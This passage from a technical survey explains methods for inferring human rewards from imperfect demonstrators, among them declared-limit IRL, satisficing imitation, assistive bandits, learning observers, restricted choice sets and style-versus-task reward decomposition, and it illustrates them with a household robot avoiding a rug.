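Rankings and labels for failure are both relative or all-or-nothing. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, instead give each demonstrator $k$ a declared limit $\varepsilon_k$ on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible. They keep every reward function that respects all the limits:

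$$\mathcal R(\mathcal D)=\bigcap_{k=1}^{K}\Big\{r:\ \max_{d}\,r^{\top}d-r^{\top}d_k\le\varepsilon_k\Big\}$$

The list $d_k$ gives the share of demonstrator $k$'s time spent on each state-action pair, with later steps counting for less, and $r$ lists the reward for each pair. The demonstrator's average reward is $r^\top d_k$, and the maximum is the best average any policy could achieve. Kim and colleagues make the rewards non-negative and scale them to add up to 1, because a limit would be meaningless without a fixed scale.

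For each alternative policy $d$, the limit requires $r^\top(d-d_k)\le\varepsilon_k$, which is a linear constraint on the rewards. Listing every policy would be impractical, so Kim and colleagues add an unknown value for each state and require these values to satisfy the Bellman inequalities. A standard linear-programming solver can then search the set of rewards that meet the constraints. The method doesn't require β or an explanation of why people fall short of optimal behavior.

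In the kitchen example, suppose the person who takes the long route 8 times in 10 loses less than half a step per trip, on average, to mistakes. If crossing the rug is worse than walking 3 extra steps, the two short trips are mistakes, and the average loss is $0.2(w-3)$. If it is better than that, the eight long trips are mistakes, and the average loss is $0.8(3-w)$. Keeping both losses under 0.5 leaves values of $w$ between about 2.4 and 5.5. Suppose a second person feels the same about the rug but chooses at random, and loses less than one step per trip on average. Their trips allow values between 1 and 5, so this worse demonstrator still narrows the combined range to between about 2.4 and 5.

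Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set. It shrinks exactly when

$$\varepsilon'<\max_{r\in\mathcal R(\mathcal D)}\big(\max_d r^\top d-r^\top d'\big)$$

where $d'$ and $\varepsilon'$ belong to the new person. In other words, at least one of the remaining reward functions must make this person look worse than their limit allows. A simpler test is enough but not necessary. Take the share of time that the new person spends on state-action pairs nobody has visited before, and divide it by the number of pairs that people have visited. The set shrinks if the limit is below the result. With a share of 20 per cent and 100 visited pairs, the limit must be below 0.002. This is less strict than it looks, because rewards that add up to 1 are small on average.

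### How much the limits recover

Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about how far the true optimal policy could fall short under any reward function remaining in the set. They assume that no declared limit rules out a correct reward function.

One theorem requires the demonstrators to be close to optimal when combined. If some mixture of their behaviour visits state-action pairs about as often as the optimal policy does, and the average of their limits, weighted the same way, is small, then that policy is also nearly optimal under every remaining reward function. Its shortfall is at most the difference in visits plus the weighted average of the limits.

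The other theorem doesn't need any demonstrator to be close to optimal, but their mistakes must be varied enough. For every seriously wrong reward function, there must be a demonstrator whose shortfall under a correct one is already close to their limit. Switching to the wrong reward function must also widen the gap between that demonstrator and the optimal policy, which pushes the shortfall past the limit and rules the wrong function out. Finitely many demonstrators can be enough. The limit has to be close to the demonstrator's true shortfall, so a safe overestimate isn't sufficient.

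Neither theorem narrows the set of possible reward functions to the person's own. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it satisfies every constraint and remains in the set.

Kim and colleagues also prove that two common alternatives can keep a constant error even on data for which their first theorem guarantees an arbitrarily small one. The first is maximum entropy IRL with each person's β fixed in advance according to their limit. Suppose one person nearly always picks the right one of two actions, two others always pick the wrong one, and β is 1 for all three. The best fit makes the wrong action better by about 0.7, when the largest possible difference is 1. A strict limit for the good demonstrator would rule this out. A higher β for that person would help, but with enough bad demonstrators the best fit could still favor the wrong action. The proof doesn't cover methods that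 estimate β from the data, such as IRLEED.

The counterexample to ranking methods such as T-REX has three actions. The rankings place demonstrators who choose the first or second action above one who chooses the third, and T-REX wrongly gives all the reward to the second. The example has no comparisons between demonstrators who choose the first action and those who mostly choose the second. Adding them would correct the result, so the counterexample is a weaker objection to rankings than it seems.

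### Tests with portals and arithmetic

For an experiment, Kim and colleagues built 20-by-20 grids with 20 portals that serve as short cuts. Each simulated demonstrator knew only some of the portals. The error is how far the true optimal policy falls short under the inferred reward, so lower is better:

| Demonstrators | Method | Error with 1 demonstrator | Error with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Declared limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
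| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Declared limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are the most interesting because nobody in that group was close to optimal. Maximum entropy IRL hardly improved with more demonstrators, because most of them walked past any given portal. The method with limits could combine what each demonstrator knew. The error measure is lenient, though, since a constant reward would have zero error.

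In a second experiment, a small language model learned to score answers to arithmetic questions that require up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. When trained on demonstrations from all five, the model preferred the correct answer to one with a single wrong tool 75 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent when trained on one demonstrator. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

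The method with limits had an advantage in this comparison because it was also given a set of bad answers in which every tool was "unknown". Those answers contained the same error the demonstrators made, so they acted much like labelled failures. Every demonstrator in both experiments was artificial.

### Choosing one reward from the set

A robot needs one reward function to act on. Kim and colleagues choose the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy known to be poor. In the arithmetic test, the bad answers served as this baseline. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead choose a centroid, the average of the reward functions in the set.

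The choice can change what the robot does. In the kitchen, the centre of the range from 2.4 to 5 is about $w=3.7$. If the baseline picks routes at random, the demonstrators look best at $w=5$, because they take the long route more often than the baseline does. With either value, the robot would take a detour of 3 extra steps, but it would take one of 4 only with $w=5$.

An optimal demonstrator would narrow the set much more. According to Kim and colleagues, Poiani and colleagues (2024) showed that poor demonstrators can reduce the ambiguity that remains after watching an optimal one. Kim and colleagues do without an optimal demonstrator, but they need correct limits. When the limits are unknown, they suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking how well the resulting reward performs, which requires some other measure of good performance.

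### Good enough for the person

People often don't try to do a task as well as possible. The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that they "satisfice", meaning they settle for something acceptable. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) treats each demonstration as acceptable to the person who gave it, without trying to infer that person's standards.

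Their method needs a list of costs, such as steps taken or time spent on the rug. If the robot does at least as well as a demonstration on every cost, the person should accept the result, however they weigh the costs against each other. For a robot run ξ and a demonstration $\tilde\xi$, the method measures the shortfall as

$$\text{subdom}(\xi,\tilde\xi)=\sum_k\max\big(0,\ \alpha_k\,(f_k(\xi)-f_k(\tilde\xi))+1\big)$$

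where $f_k$ is the amount of cost $k$ and $\alpha_k$ sets the margin. The sum is zero only if the robot beats the demonstration on every cost by at least $1/\alpha_k$. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to make it small. Under certain conditions, the share of new demonstrations that the policy satisfies is on average at least the share of training demonstrations that it beats by the full margin.

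This suits the person who avoids the rug. Their long trip takes 7 steps and never touches the rug, so a 6-step route around the rug would be an improvement. The 4-step route across it would not be acceptable, because it adds contact with the rug. The robot can respect the detour without estimating $w$. It would also keep the detour if the person wrongly thought the rug was wet. It would fail someone who took the long way to enjoy the view from a window, because for them fewer steps are not an improvement.

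Tests on five simulated tasks show how pursuing one inferred reward can lose the demonstrators' style. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, T-REX kept the pole up almost perfectly but moved the cart much further than the demonstrators did. Its runs were hardly ever at least as good as a demonstration on every measure. Runs by the main version of the satisficing method did this 2.6 times as often as a randomly chosen demonstration. But T-REX does not always lose the style. In an earlier test by Brown and colleagues, a simulated robot had seen only slow crawling, so it had no example to show that crawling was the problem. It learned to crawl nearly four times as far, although walking upright would have been much faster.

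Shah, Agadakos and colleagues also collected landings by non-expert players of Lunar Lander. The main version of their method averaged 193 points, compared with 173 for the players, while all the competing methods scored below zero. Four other versions scored between −487 and 6, so the result may depend on details of the training. The method produces a policy but no reward function, so it can't be used to explain what the players wanted.

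### Whose judgement of quality

Most of these methods depend on someone's opinion of what counts as good, so a housemate who thinks the detour is silly can cause them to infer the wrong goal.

Brown and colleagues collected six votes on each pair of videos and used the most common answer. This makes sense when the votes are noisy guesses about a game's score. But in a household of five where only one person minds the rug, it would rank every short trip above every long one and ignore that person's preference. If all five votes were used, the preference would affect the fit, but the best fit would be $w=1.61$ for everyone, and the robot would still cross the rug.

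Declared limits can also fail less visibly. Suppose one person always takes the long route because crossing the rug is as bad for them as 6 steps, and a housemate who doesn't mind the rug always takes the short one. Both act perfectly by their own standards, so a limit of half a step seems generous for each. The long trips then require $w$ to be at least 2.5, and the short ones require it to be at most 3.5. This range contains neither person's true value, but the robot gets no warning because the range isn't empty.

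The method assumes that everyone shares one reward function. If that function is the housemate's, the other person's trips are 3 steps worse than optimal, so a correct limit must be at least 3. But with a limit of 3, the long trips no longer rule out any value of $w \ge 0$, because the limit already allows the detour to be a 3-step mistake.

Letting people judge their own trips avoids this problem if the robot also learns a separate reward function for each person. But someone who falsely believes the rug is wet would still rank the long trip higher, so their ranking can't correct for that belief.

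## Demonstrators who are still learning or physically limited

A ranking or a label can show that a trip went badly without showing why. A newcomer to the household may take the long route around the rug because they haven't yet learned which route suits them, while someone with a walking frame may be unable to cross the rug. Standard IRL assumes that both could have crossed it and knew what crossing it would be worth to them, so it wrongly infers that both prefer the long route.

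### Helping someone who doesn't yet know what they like

Researchers often study learners with bandit problems. In each round, a person picks one of several options and finds out how rewarding it was, but learns nothing about the others. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) adds a robot to this problem. The person asks for an option, the robot decides which option to carry out, and only the person sees the reward.

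If the person already knew what they liked and made only random slips, the robot could carry out whatever they had asked for most often. With a learner, the same rule can fail permanently. Suppose a newcomer always asks for the route that has been better on average so far, and happens to spill the tea on their first trip across the rug. They ask for the long route from then on, the robot takes it, and neither finds out that the short route would suit the newcomer better. A robot can avoid this by sometimes taking the neglected route anyway, less and less often. The team proved that such a robot will settle on the best option if the person asks most often for the option with the best average so far.

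They also simulated people choosing among four options for 50 rounds, where each choice paid either 1 or nothing. The table gives the change in total reward when a robot helped:

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot assumes the right strategy | Robot assumes the person knows the rewards but sometimes slips |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with occasional random picks | +2.13 | −3.95 |
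| Repeats an option that paid, switches after one that didn't | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option in proportion to its chance of being the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might still turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal learning | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Helping a learner as if they were a noisy expert was worse than not helping in four of the five cases. For three of the five strategies, an observer with this model also gave the true rewards a lower probability after seeing five choices than before seeing any.

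The second strategy is a poor way to learn alone, but it benefited most from the robot's help. The person's next request always reveals whether the last option gave a reward, so the robot can in theory do as well as the best learner who sees the rewards directly. How easily a robot can help someone therefore depends on how much their choices reveal as well as how well they learn. No real people took part, and Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list realistic human strategies as future work.

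### What an observer can recover by watching

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues consider an observer who can only watch. They first assume a no-regret learner, whose mistakes cost less and less on average. If $\ell_t$ is the reward that the learner loses at time $t$ by not making the best choice, then after $T$ choices

$$\ell_1+\ell_2+\dots+\ell_T\;\le\; f(T),\qquad \frac{f(T)}{T}\to 0$$

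The total on the left is the learner's regret. The definition leaves open how the person learns.

To find a good action, the observer only has to copy the learner's last one. It estimates a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for all others. Acting on this estimate repeats each of the learner's mistakes one step later. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer loses a total of at most $1+f(T)$, where the 1 covers the first step, when there is nothing to copy. If a newcomer loses 12 points over 100 trips, a robot that copies them loses at most 13. For tasks with several states, the observer copies the last action in each state, and the limit becomes the number of states plus $f(T)$.

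This estimate is essentially the reward function in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair. It is good enough for carrying cups in the same kitchen. But it contains nothing about the rug, so the robot can't use it to plan a route after somebody moves the rug.

No observer can guarantee much more from a no-regret learner. A learner might happen to pick the same good action from the first step and never try another. They would have no regret whether the other actions were worthless or equally good. The observer sees identical choices in both cases, so in at least one of them its estimate of the rewards stays wrong, and its total error grows in proportion to $T$. For the same reason, the observer can't guarantee that it will recover the choice probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational person with those rewards.

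Abdel Sadek and colleagues get further by assuming that the learner converges to Boltzmann choice. At time $t$, this learner picks action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\hat R_t(a))$, where $\hat R_t$ is their current estimate of the rewards. The errors in these estimates may add up to at most $f(T)$, which must again grow more slowly than $T$. Because this person keeps choosing worse options now and then, the frequencies show how much worse those options are. The observer computes the share $p_t(a)$ of past choices that went to each action and inverts the Boltzmann rule:

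$$R_t(a)=\frac1\beta\Big(\log p_t(a)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a'}\log p_t(a')\Big)+\frac{\sigma}{|\mathcal A|}$$

$|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. The constant σ fixes the sum of the rewards by convention.

For two routes, this is the calculation that gave a dislike of 4.39 steps at β = 1. Suppose a newcomer with that dislike takes each route five times while learning their way around, and then takes the long route on 80 per cent of trips. The estimated dislike rises from 3.62 steps after 20 trips to 4.22 after 110 and 4.37 after 1,010, as the early trips distort it less.

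A theorem says how quickly this happens. Suppose the observer has seen $n$ choices out of an eventual $T$, and the learner has tried every action. With probability $1-\epsilon$, the largest error in any action's reward is then at most

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\Big(\frac{2}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{2L}{n}}+\frac{f(n)}{n}\Big),\qquad L=\log\frac{2|\mathcal A|(T-1)}{\epsilon}$$

The first term in the brackets comes from estimating probabilities from a limited number of choices, and the second comes from the learner's mistakes. κ is the smallest probability of any action, whether observed or true. If someone crosses the rug on only 1 trip in 100, $1/\kappa$ is at least 100, so the guarantee is weakest for very consistent people.

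The observer also has to know β. A similar theorem covers action values in tasks with several states. The sum of these values in each state is again fixed by convention, so the ambiguity from potential shaping remains. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need perfect estimates of every action's value, which real people don't have.

For a Boltzmann learner in a single state, the team conjecture that some algorithm can match the choice probabilities with a total KL error of order $\beta\sqrt{|\mathcal A|T}$. They conjecture a similar rate for several states. Either result would also limit the loss from acting on the estimate. The theorem above already gives a weaker limit in the single-state case, because if the estimated rewards are wrong by at most $e$, the action that looks best is at most $2e$ worse than the true best. Unlike the theorem's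 bound, the conjectured rates don't get worse when an action is rare.

### Evidence from the learning itself

The lucky person in the impossibility proof never explores. Someone who tries several options can reveal more, because how soon they give up on an option may depend on how bad it is. A newcomer who abandons the short route after 2 trips probably found it much worse than the alternative, while one who alternates between routes for 30 trips probably found little difference.

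Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, turned this idea into estimates of how rewarding each option is, using only one learner's sequence of choices. They also proved a limit on the accuracy of any such estimate. If $\mu_i$ is the average reward of a worse option and $n_i$ is how often the learner tries it, the expected error in the harder of two similar problems is at least

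$$\frac1{16}\min\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathbb E[n_i]}},\,1\Big)$$

An efficient learner soon stops trying bad options, and therefore leaves little evidence about them.

The estimates require the observer to know the learner's algorithm. Suppose the newcomer decides in advance to try each route ten times and then keep the better one. The observer can tell from these choices which route did better, but not by how much, because the newcomer would try each route ten times whatever the difference. Guo and colleagues show that even when learners do adapt, counting how often they tried each option isn't enough to make the error vanish.

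For tasks with many steps, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, infer the reward from a change in policy. Their learner works out what each action is worth under the current policy $\pi_1$, then switches to a policy $\pi_2$ that applies the Boltzmann rule to those values. The logarithm of $\pi_2$ reveals the values up to a constant in each state. Removing the part that comes from later steps leaves a reward function:

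$$\bar r(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi_2(a\mid s)+\alpha\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_1(\cdot\mid s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot\mid s')\big)\big]$$

Here α corresponds to 1/β. The recovered reward equals the true reward up to potential shaping, so the two rewards have the same optimal policy. In a small grid, an observer who knew both of the learner's policies exactly found the optimal policy, which scored 5.68, although the learner had scored only 0.72.

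Real observers see actions instead of policies, so Jacq and colleagues also estimated the policies from recordings. In the grid, the observer outperformed three of four kinds of simulated learner and did slightly worse than the fourth. It also outperformed the learner's last observed policy on three of four simulated robots. On the fourth, a one-legged hopper, the observer did worse than the learner had at the start. Jacq and colleagues suspect that because the hopper often fell early in training, the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding. A robot watching a clumsy newcomer could similarly infer that spills are rewarding.

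Later methods use different but equally specific models of improvement. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) assumes that the observer sees the learner's policy parameters after each update. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) drops that requirement but assumes a known, small learning rate. When the learner is a person, the observer has access to neither the policy parameters nor the learning rate.

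In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade have the more modest aim of estimating the learner's current beliefs about the options. Their model accounts for how uncertain the learner still is. Suppose someone chooses between two routes and takes the long one with probability 0.8. In one version of the model, this implies a believed difference of 1.68 between the routes if their uncertainty about each is 1, but only 0.50 if it has fallen to 0.3. The same choice frequency therefore implies a smaller believed difference as the person gains experience. A model with a fixed β would infer the same difference in both cases.

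The method works only while the person is still exploring. Once they almost always take one route, a tiny error in the estimated probability produces a large error in the estimate of how much the person believes the routes differ. The observer also needs to estimate the choice probabilities at each moment, which is hard when the person makes each choice only once. If the newcomer wrongly believes that the rug is slippery, the method will at best recover that belief.

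### When the person could not have done otherwise

More experience won't help someone whose body or controls prevent them from taking the better action. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, address this problem with disabled users of assistive robot arms in mind. In their main example, someone steering an arm with a joystick tries to keep a cup of coffee upright, but can at best tilt it without turning it over. An observer who assumes that they could have held it level will infer that they wanted to spill some coffee.

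The remedy is to compare a demonstration only with the alternatives in the person's choice set Ξ:

$$P(\xi\mid\theta,\Xi)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,r_\theta(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'\in\Xi}\exp(\beta\,r_\theta(\xi'))}$$

ξ is the demonstrated trajectory and $r_\theta(\xi)$ is its total reward under the weights θ. This is the Boltzmann rule again, except that the sum leaves out whatever the person couldn't do.

If the walking frame rules out the short route, the long route is the only member of Ξ. The top and bottom of the fraction are then equal, and

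$$P(\text{long}\mid\theta,\{\text{long}\})=\frac{\exp(\beta\,r_\theta(\text{long}))}{\exp(\beta\,r_\theta(\text{long}))}=1$$

for every reward function. A thousand such trips would tell the robot nothing about whether the person minds the rug.

The choice set can also change from trip to trip. Suppose the person used the frame on the eight long trips, but on the other two a housemate lent them an arm, so both routes were possible. Only those two trips are evidence of how the person feels about the rug, and they crossed it both times. At β = 1, this evidence favours not minding the rug over a dislike of 4.39 steps by about 23 to one. A robot that assumed both routes were always possible would favour the dislike by nearly 300 million to one.

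### Which way to err

A robot rarely knows exactly which options a person has. Jonnavittula and Losey compare the two ways it can be wrong, assuming the person always picks the best option available. If the robot includes options the person doesn't have, it may reject the true reward function because one of those options would have scored higher under it. In the worst case, it becomes certain of a wrong reward function. If the robot leaves out options the person does have, it rejects too few reward functions, and in the worst case it learns nothing. They therefore recommend that robots underestimate what people can do.

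This advice protects the person with the frame but disadvantages the person who dislikes the rug. If the robot wrongly leaves the short route out of the second person's choice set, it ignores good evidence of a real preference and relies on its earlier assumptions. This mistake is still easier to correct than false certainty, provided the robot recognises its uncertainty and asks.

People try to show good behaviour, so waiting for them to demonstrate the limits of their ability would take too long. Suppose someone could either tilt the cup or turn it over, and β is 5. Even after 50 demonstrations, there is at most a 29 per cent chance that they have turned it over. Jonnavittula and Losey instead generate alternatives from each demonstration. They add small random deviations and look for similar movements, some that need fewer joystick commands and others in which the commands change less.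 If these alternatives spill more coffee than the person did, the robot infers that the person wants the cup upright.

The method assumes that people could have done anything simpler than what they did. This is plausible when they are moving a joystick, but less so when they are moving their bodies. Walking straight across the rug takes fewer steps and turns than going around it, so a careless version of the method could count that route among a person's options even though they can't take it with a walking frame.

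Jonnavittula and Losey tested the method on 10 Virginia Tech students, whose average age was 22. Each student gave three to five demonstrations of three tasks, using a two-axis joystick to control a seven-jointed robot arm. The researchers made perfect demonstrations impossible. Students had to reach around an obstacle without being able to rotate the gripper, stack a marker while the arm moved erratically, and move coffee with controls that also tilted it.

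The new method estimated the reward more accurately than Bayesian IRL with an unrestricted choice set, and its policies had lower regret. It also beat a version that, like D-REX, used only random deviations. Jonnavittula and Losey present these results in a graph without exact figures. The students also rated the new method higher in a survey (p < 0.01). The study supports the method for awkward controls, but no disabled users tested it, and the researchers chose the goals and the limits.

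Some people may find it easier to judge a movement than to demonstrate one. In *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators*, participants watched a robot arm pass an obstacle and released a joystick when the arm came too close. The system also learned to detect brain signals that occur when someone notices an error, and used them to infer how the arm should move. It detected these signals better in some people than in others. Like pointing, this feedback doesn't require the person to steer the arm well.

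### Studies of people with disabilities or clinical conditions

There are few studies of people with motor, neurological or psychiatric conditions. Most are small or only loosely related, and they rarely involve inferring what someone wants from how they do an everyday task.

Most work on movement uses inverse optimal control, a method closely related to IRL that fits weights to physical costs such as effort. *An inverse optimization approach to understand human acquisition of kinematic coordination* cites a reaching experiment in which mechanical energy accounted for about 40 per cent of the total cost and smooth joint movement for about 35 per cent.

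Bečanović, Bonnet and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control of Muscle Force Sharing During Pathological Gait*, applied this approach to two men, aged 79 and 62, who each had one leg weakened by a stroke. They analysed 10 walking cycles per man and looked for the weighting of 15 cost functions that best reproduced the forces in each leg's muscles. For the stronger legs, the largest weights were on measures of muscle activation. For the weaker legs, muscle power received weights of 0.56 and 0.90. The weights for one man's weaker leg worked poorly for the other's, with the typical error rising from 213 to 283 newtons in one direction.

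The method inferred different cost functions for each man's two legs, though he presumably had only one set of preferences. Bečanović and colleagues suggest that the power term may reflect spasticity, an involuntary stiffness that depends on how fast a muscle moves. If so, the method has recorded an impairment as a goal. Reading these weights as preferences would repeat the mistake about the walking frame at the level of muscles. The study had only two participants, so it can't show how common this pattern is.

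Researchers can also represent the impairment in the body model, which keeps it out of the reward function. *Physics-Based Simulations to Predict the Differential Effects of Motor Control*, a case study of cerebral palsy, uses an objective function from earlier work to predict how someone with impaired muscles and bones would walk. This approach assumes the objective instead of inferring it.

Other projects have different aims. Unni, Sinha and colleagues (2017) wanted to use costs inferred from arm bending as a sign of disease (*Neuromechanical Cost Functionals Governing Motor Control for Early Screening of Motor Disorders*). Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) inferred one objective for a person and a wearable robot walking together, which doesn't separate the person's wishes from the machine's contribution (*Inferring Human-Robot Performance Objectives During Locomotion Using Inverse Reinforcement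 Learning*). Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) inferred the rewards of intensive care clinicians, not those of their patients (*Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*).

The closest psychiatric work measures traits in people not recruited as patients. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated motorway. Their model combines policies with different planning horizons and weights them according to the situation. It predicted 64.7 per cent of actions in new road-crossing episodes, compared with 54.9 per cent for a standard IRL method, and 71.8 against 62.9 per cent on the motorway. Measures of planning depth correlated with self-reported anxiety in one task and impulsive movement in the other.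 These correlations don't show whether anxious people plan differently or care more about avoiding a collision.

Some conditions may also affect how much someone explores. *Sequential sampling models in computational psychiatry* (2013) describes an experiment in which people with schizophrenia who had a reduced capacity for pleasure were less willing to try actions that might bring larger rewards. The experimenters set the rewards, so they didn't have to infer them. In daily life, an observer could easily mistake this reluctance for a settled preference, and the person's choices would give little evidence about the options they never tried.

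## Separating the shared task from personal style

Even if everyone in a household is experienced and can take either route, they may carry the cup differently because their preferences differ. Suppose nine people don't mind crossing the rug and a tenth dislikes it as much as walking 4.39 extra steps. A robot that pools everyone's trips and fits one reward function at β = 1 will infer that crossing the rug is as bad as about 1 extra step, which doesn't match any of the ten people's preferences.

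To avoid such compromises, researchers either sort people into groups, each with its own reward function, or split each person's reward function into a shared task reward and a personal style reward.

### Grouping people by what they want

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, showed how to form the groups without being told who belongs where. They used expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between guessing each person's group and fitting a reward function to each group. The probability $u_{ij}$ that demonstrator $i$ belongs to group $j$ is

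$$u_{ij}\propto\nu_j\prod_{(s,a)\in\xi_i}\pi_j(a\mid s)$$

where $\xi_i$ is the person's recorded behaviour, $\pi_j$ is the policy that follows from the group's current reward function, and $\nu_j$ is the group's share of all demonstrators. The algorithm refits each group's reward function with these probabilities as weights, and repeats.

Once a robot has these groups, it can quickly place a newcomer in one. If one person in ten is in the group that avoids the rug, one long trip around it raises the probability that the newcomer belongs to that group from 10 to 65 per cent, and a second raises it to 97 per cent. The robot would be equally confident that a newcomer with a walking frame belonged to this group, because it has no group for people who can't cross the rug. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues applied their approach to a human driver's preferences in a simple highway simulator.

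With EM, the observer has to decide how many groups there are. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) avoids this with a Dirichlet process, a prior under which each person may join an existing group or start a new one, and is more likely to join a larger group than a smaller one. In one standard version, if nine people already form a single group, the observer gives the tenth a 10 per cent chance of starting another, before seeing any of that person's behaviour. An unusual person can therefore have a group of their own, but only if their behaviour provides enough evidence for it.

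Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, instead gave every demonstration its own reward function and assumed that these functions come from a common distribution. This lets the observer fill gaps in its knowledge of one person with what it knows about others, but it also pulls estimates for unusual people towards the majority. Suppose the robot expects dislikes of the rug to follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 step. Ten trips by the person who dislikes the rug give an estimate of 4.39 with a standard error of about 0.8. Combining this estimate with the robot's expectation gives about 2.7, so the robot would cross the rug to save 3 steps. It would need about 14 trips with the same frequencies before its estimate passed 3.

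### Groups of students and clinicians

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) used EM to group students who were learning probability with a tutoring program. Before each problem, students chose whether to solve it alone, study a worked example or solve it with the program. Islam kept the 53 of 128 students who moved up to a higher third of the class between the first test and the last, or who stayed in the top third.

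The method found four groups of 25, 13, 11 and 4 students. It predicted 79.5 per cent of held-out choices correctly, compared with 73.7 per cent for a version with one group. It still did better when Islam trained it on 24 students from one year and tested it on 29 from the next, with 74.5 per cent correct against 66.9 per cent for the one-group version. This suggests that some ways of studying recur among new students.

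The groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned, but this is weak evidence that their styles were equally good, because Islam had already removed the students who did badly and one group had only four members. The selection also excluded anyone who stayed in the middle third, no matter how deliberately they studied.

Islam then applied the method to three sets of hospital records about septic shock, a life-threatening complication of infection. The actions in these records are clinicians' treatment decisions, so the groups represent ways of treating patients rather than patients' preferences. Grouping clearly improved predictions in the largest dataset, where the F1 score, which balances missed actions against false alarms, rose from 0.634 to 0.778. In the other two datasets, grouping improved some measures and worsened others.

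Better predictions don't show that the groups have different goals. Islam's method fits a policy to each group directly, and there were no true rewards to compare with. Students in one group might share a habit or a misunderstanding, and clinicians might follow the same hospital's rules. A person's goals can also change during a session, as when a student who first asked for help begins to prefer working alone, so Islam also tested a method that cuts each session into segments and groups the segments.

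Separate groups also fail to pool what people agree on. If the tenth member of the household is in a group of one, the robot has to learn from that person's trips alone that spilling tea is bad, even though all ten people think so.

### A task reward plus a style reward

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, solve this problem by giving everyone a common component. Tennis players all want to win, for example, but some rush to the net while others wait for their opponent to attack. Their method, Multi-Style Reward Distillation (MSRD), gives style $i$ the reward function

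$$R_i(s,a)=R_0(s,a)+\alpha_i\tilde R_i(s,a)$$

$R_0$ is the task reward, $\tilde R_i$ is the style reward, and $\alpha_i$ is a weight that the researchers choose. Neural networks represent $R_0$ and each $\tilde R_i$.

MSRD extends adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), in which a reward function and a policy $\pi_i$ compete. The policy tries to earn a high reward, while the reward function learns to distinguish the policy's actions from the demonstrator's. The estimated probability that an action came from the demonstrator is

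$$D_i(s,a)=\frac{\exp R_i(s,a)}{\exp R_i(s,a)+\pi_i(a\mid s)}$$

MSRD trains the reward networks to maximise

$$\sum_i\Big[\mathbb E_{\text{demo}_i}\log D_i+\mathbb E_{\pi_i}\log(1-D_i)-\alpha_i\,\mathbb E\,\lvert\tilde R_i\rvert\Big]$$

For each style in turn, the algorithm runs the current policy, compares its behaviour with the demonstrations, updates $R_0$ and $\tilde R_i$, and then improves the policy.

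As in IRLEED, the first two terms depend only on the total reward, so they don't determine how it splits into task and style. The last term determines the split by penalising large style rewards, so training moves whatever the styles have in common into $R_0$.

### What MSRD recovered

Chen and colleagues tested MSRD on two simulated tasks. In one, a cart balanced a pole in 20 different styles, such as keeping it tilted left or right. In the other, a one-legged robot moved forward by hopping or crawling. The table gives the correlations between learned and true rewards. AIRL learned from all the styles together for the task rewards and from each style separately for the style rewards.

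| Reward | MSRD | AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Task, pole | 0.998 | 0.51 |
| Task, one-legged robot | 0.943 | 0.89 |
| Style, pole (average of 20) | 0.779 | 0.635 |
| Style, hopping | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Style, crawling | 0.93 | 0.82 |

The task reward for the pole was highest when the pole was nearly upright, even though some demonstrators preferred to tilt it. AIRL, by contrast, had mixed the task's goal with individual demonstrators' habits. For 16 of the 20 styles, the style reward was highest for the behaviour it was learned from.

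The evidence for the style rewards is weaker. On the pole task, MSRD's advantage had a p-value of 0.043 in a one-sided test, which would be about 0.086 in a two-sided test. AIRL cannot remove the task from what it learns, so its correlation with a pure style reward was bound to be lower. The demonstrators were also programs trained on the task reward plus a bonus for distinctive behavior, the same kind of sum MSRD assumes.

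In a table-tennis experiment, ten graduate students watched a video of each stroke and practised it before guiding a robot arm by hand through three strokes (push, slice and topspin), on both the forehand and the backhand. Chen and colleagues kept only recordings in which the ball landed on the other side and the movement closely resembled the assigned stroke. After 30 minutes of training per stroke, the robot hit 83 per cent of the balls. Its best stroke, topspin, returned 90 per cent of them successfully.

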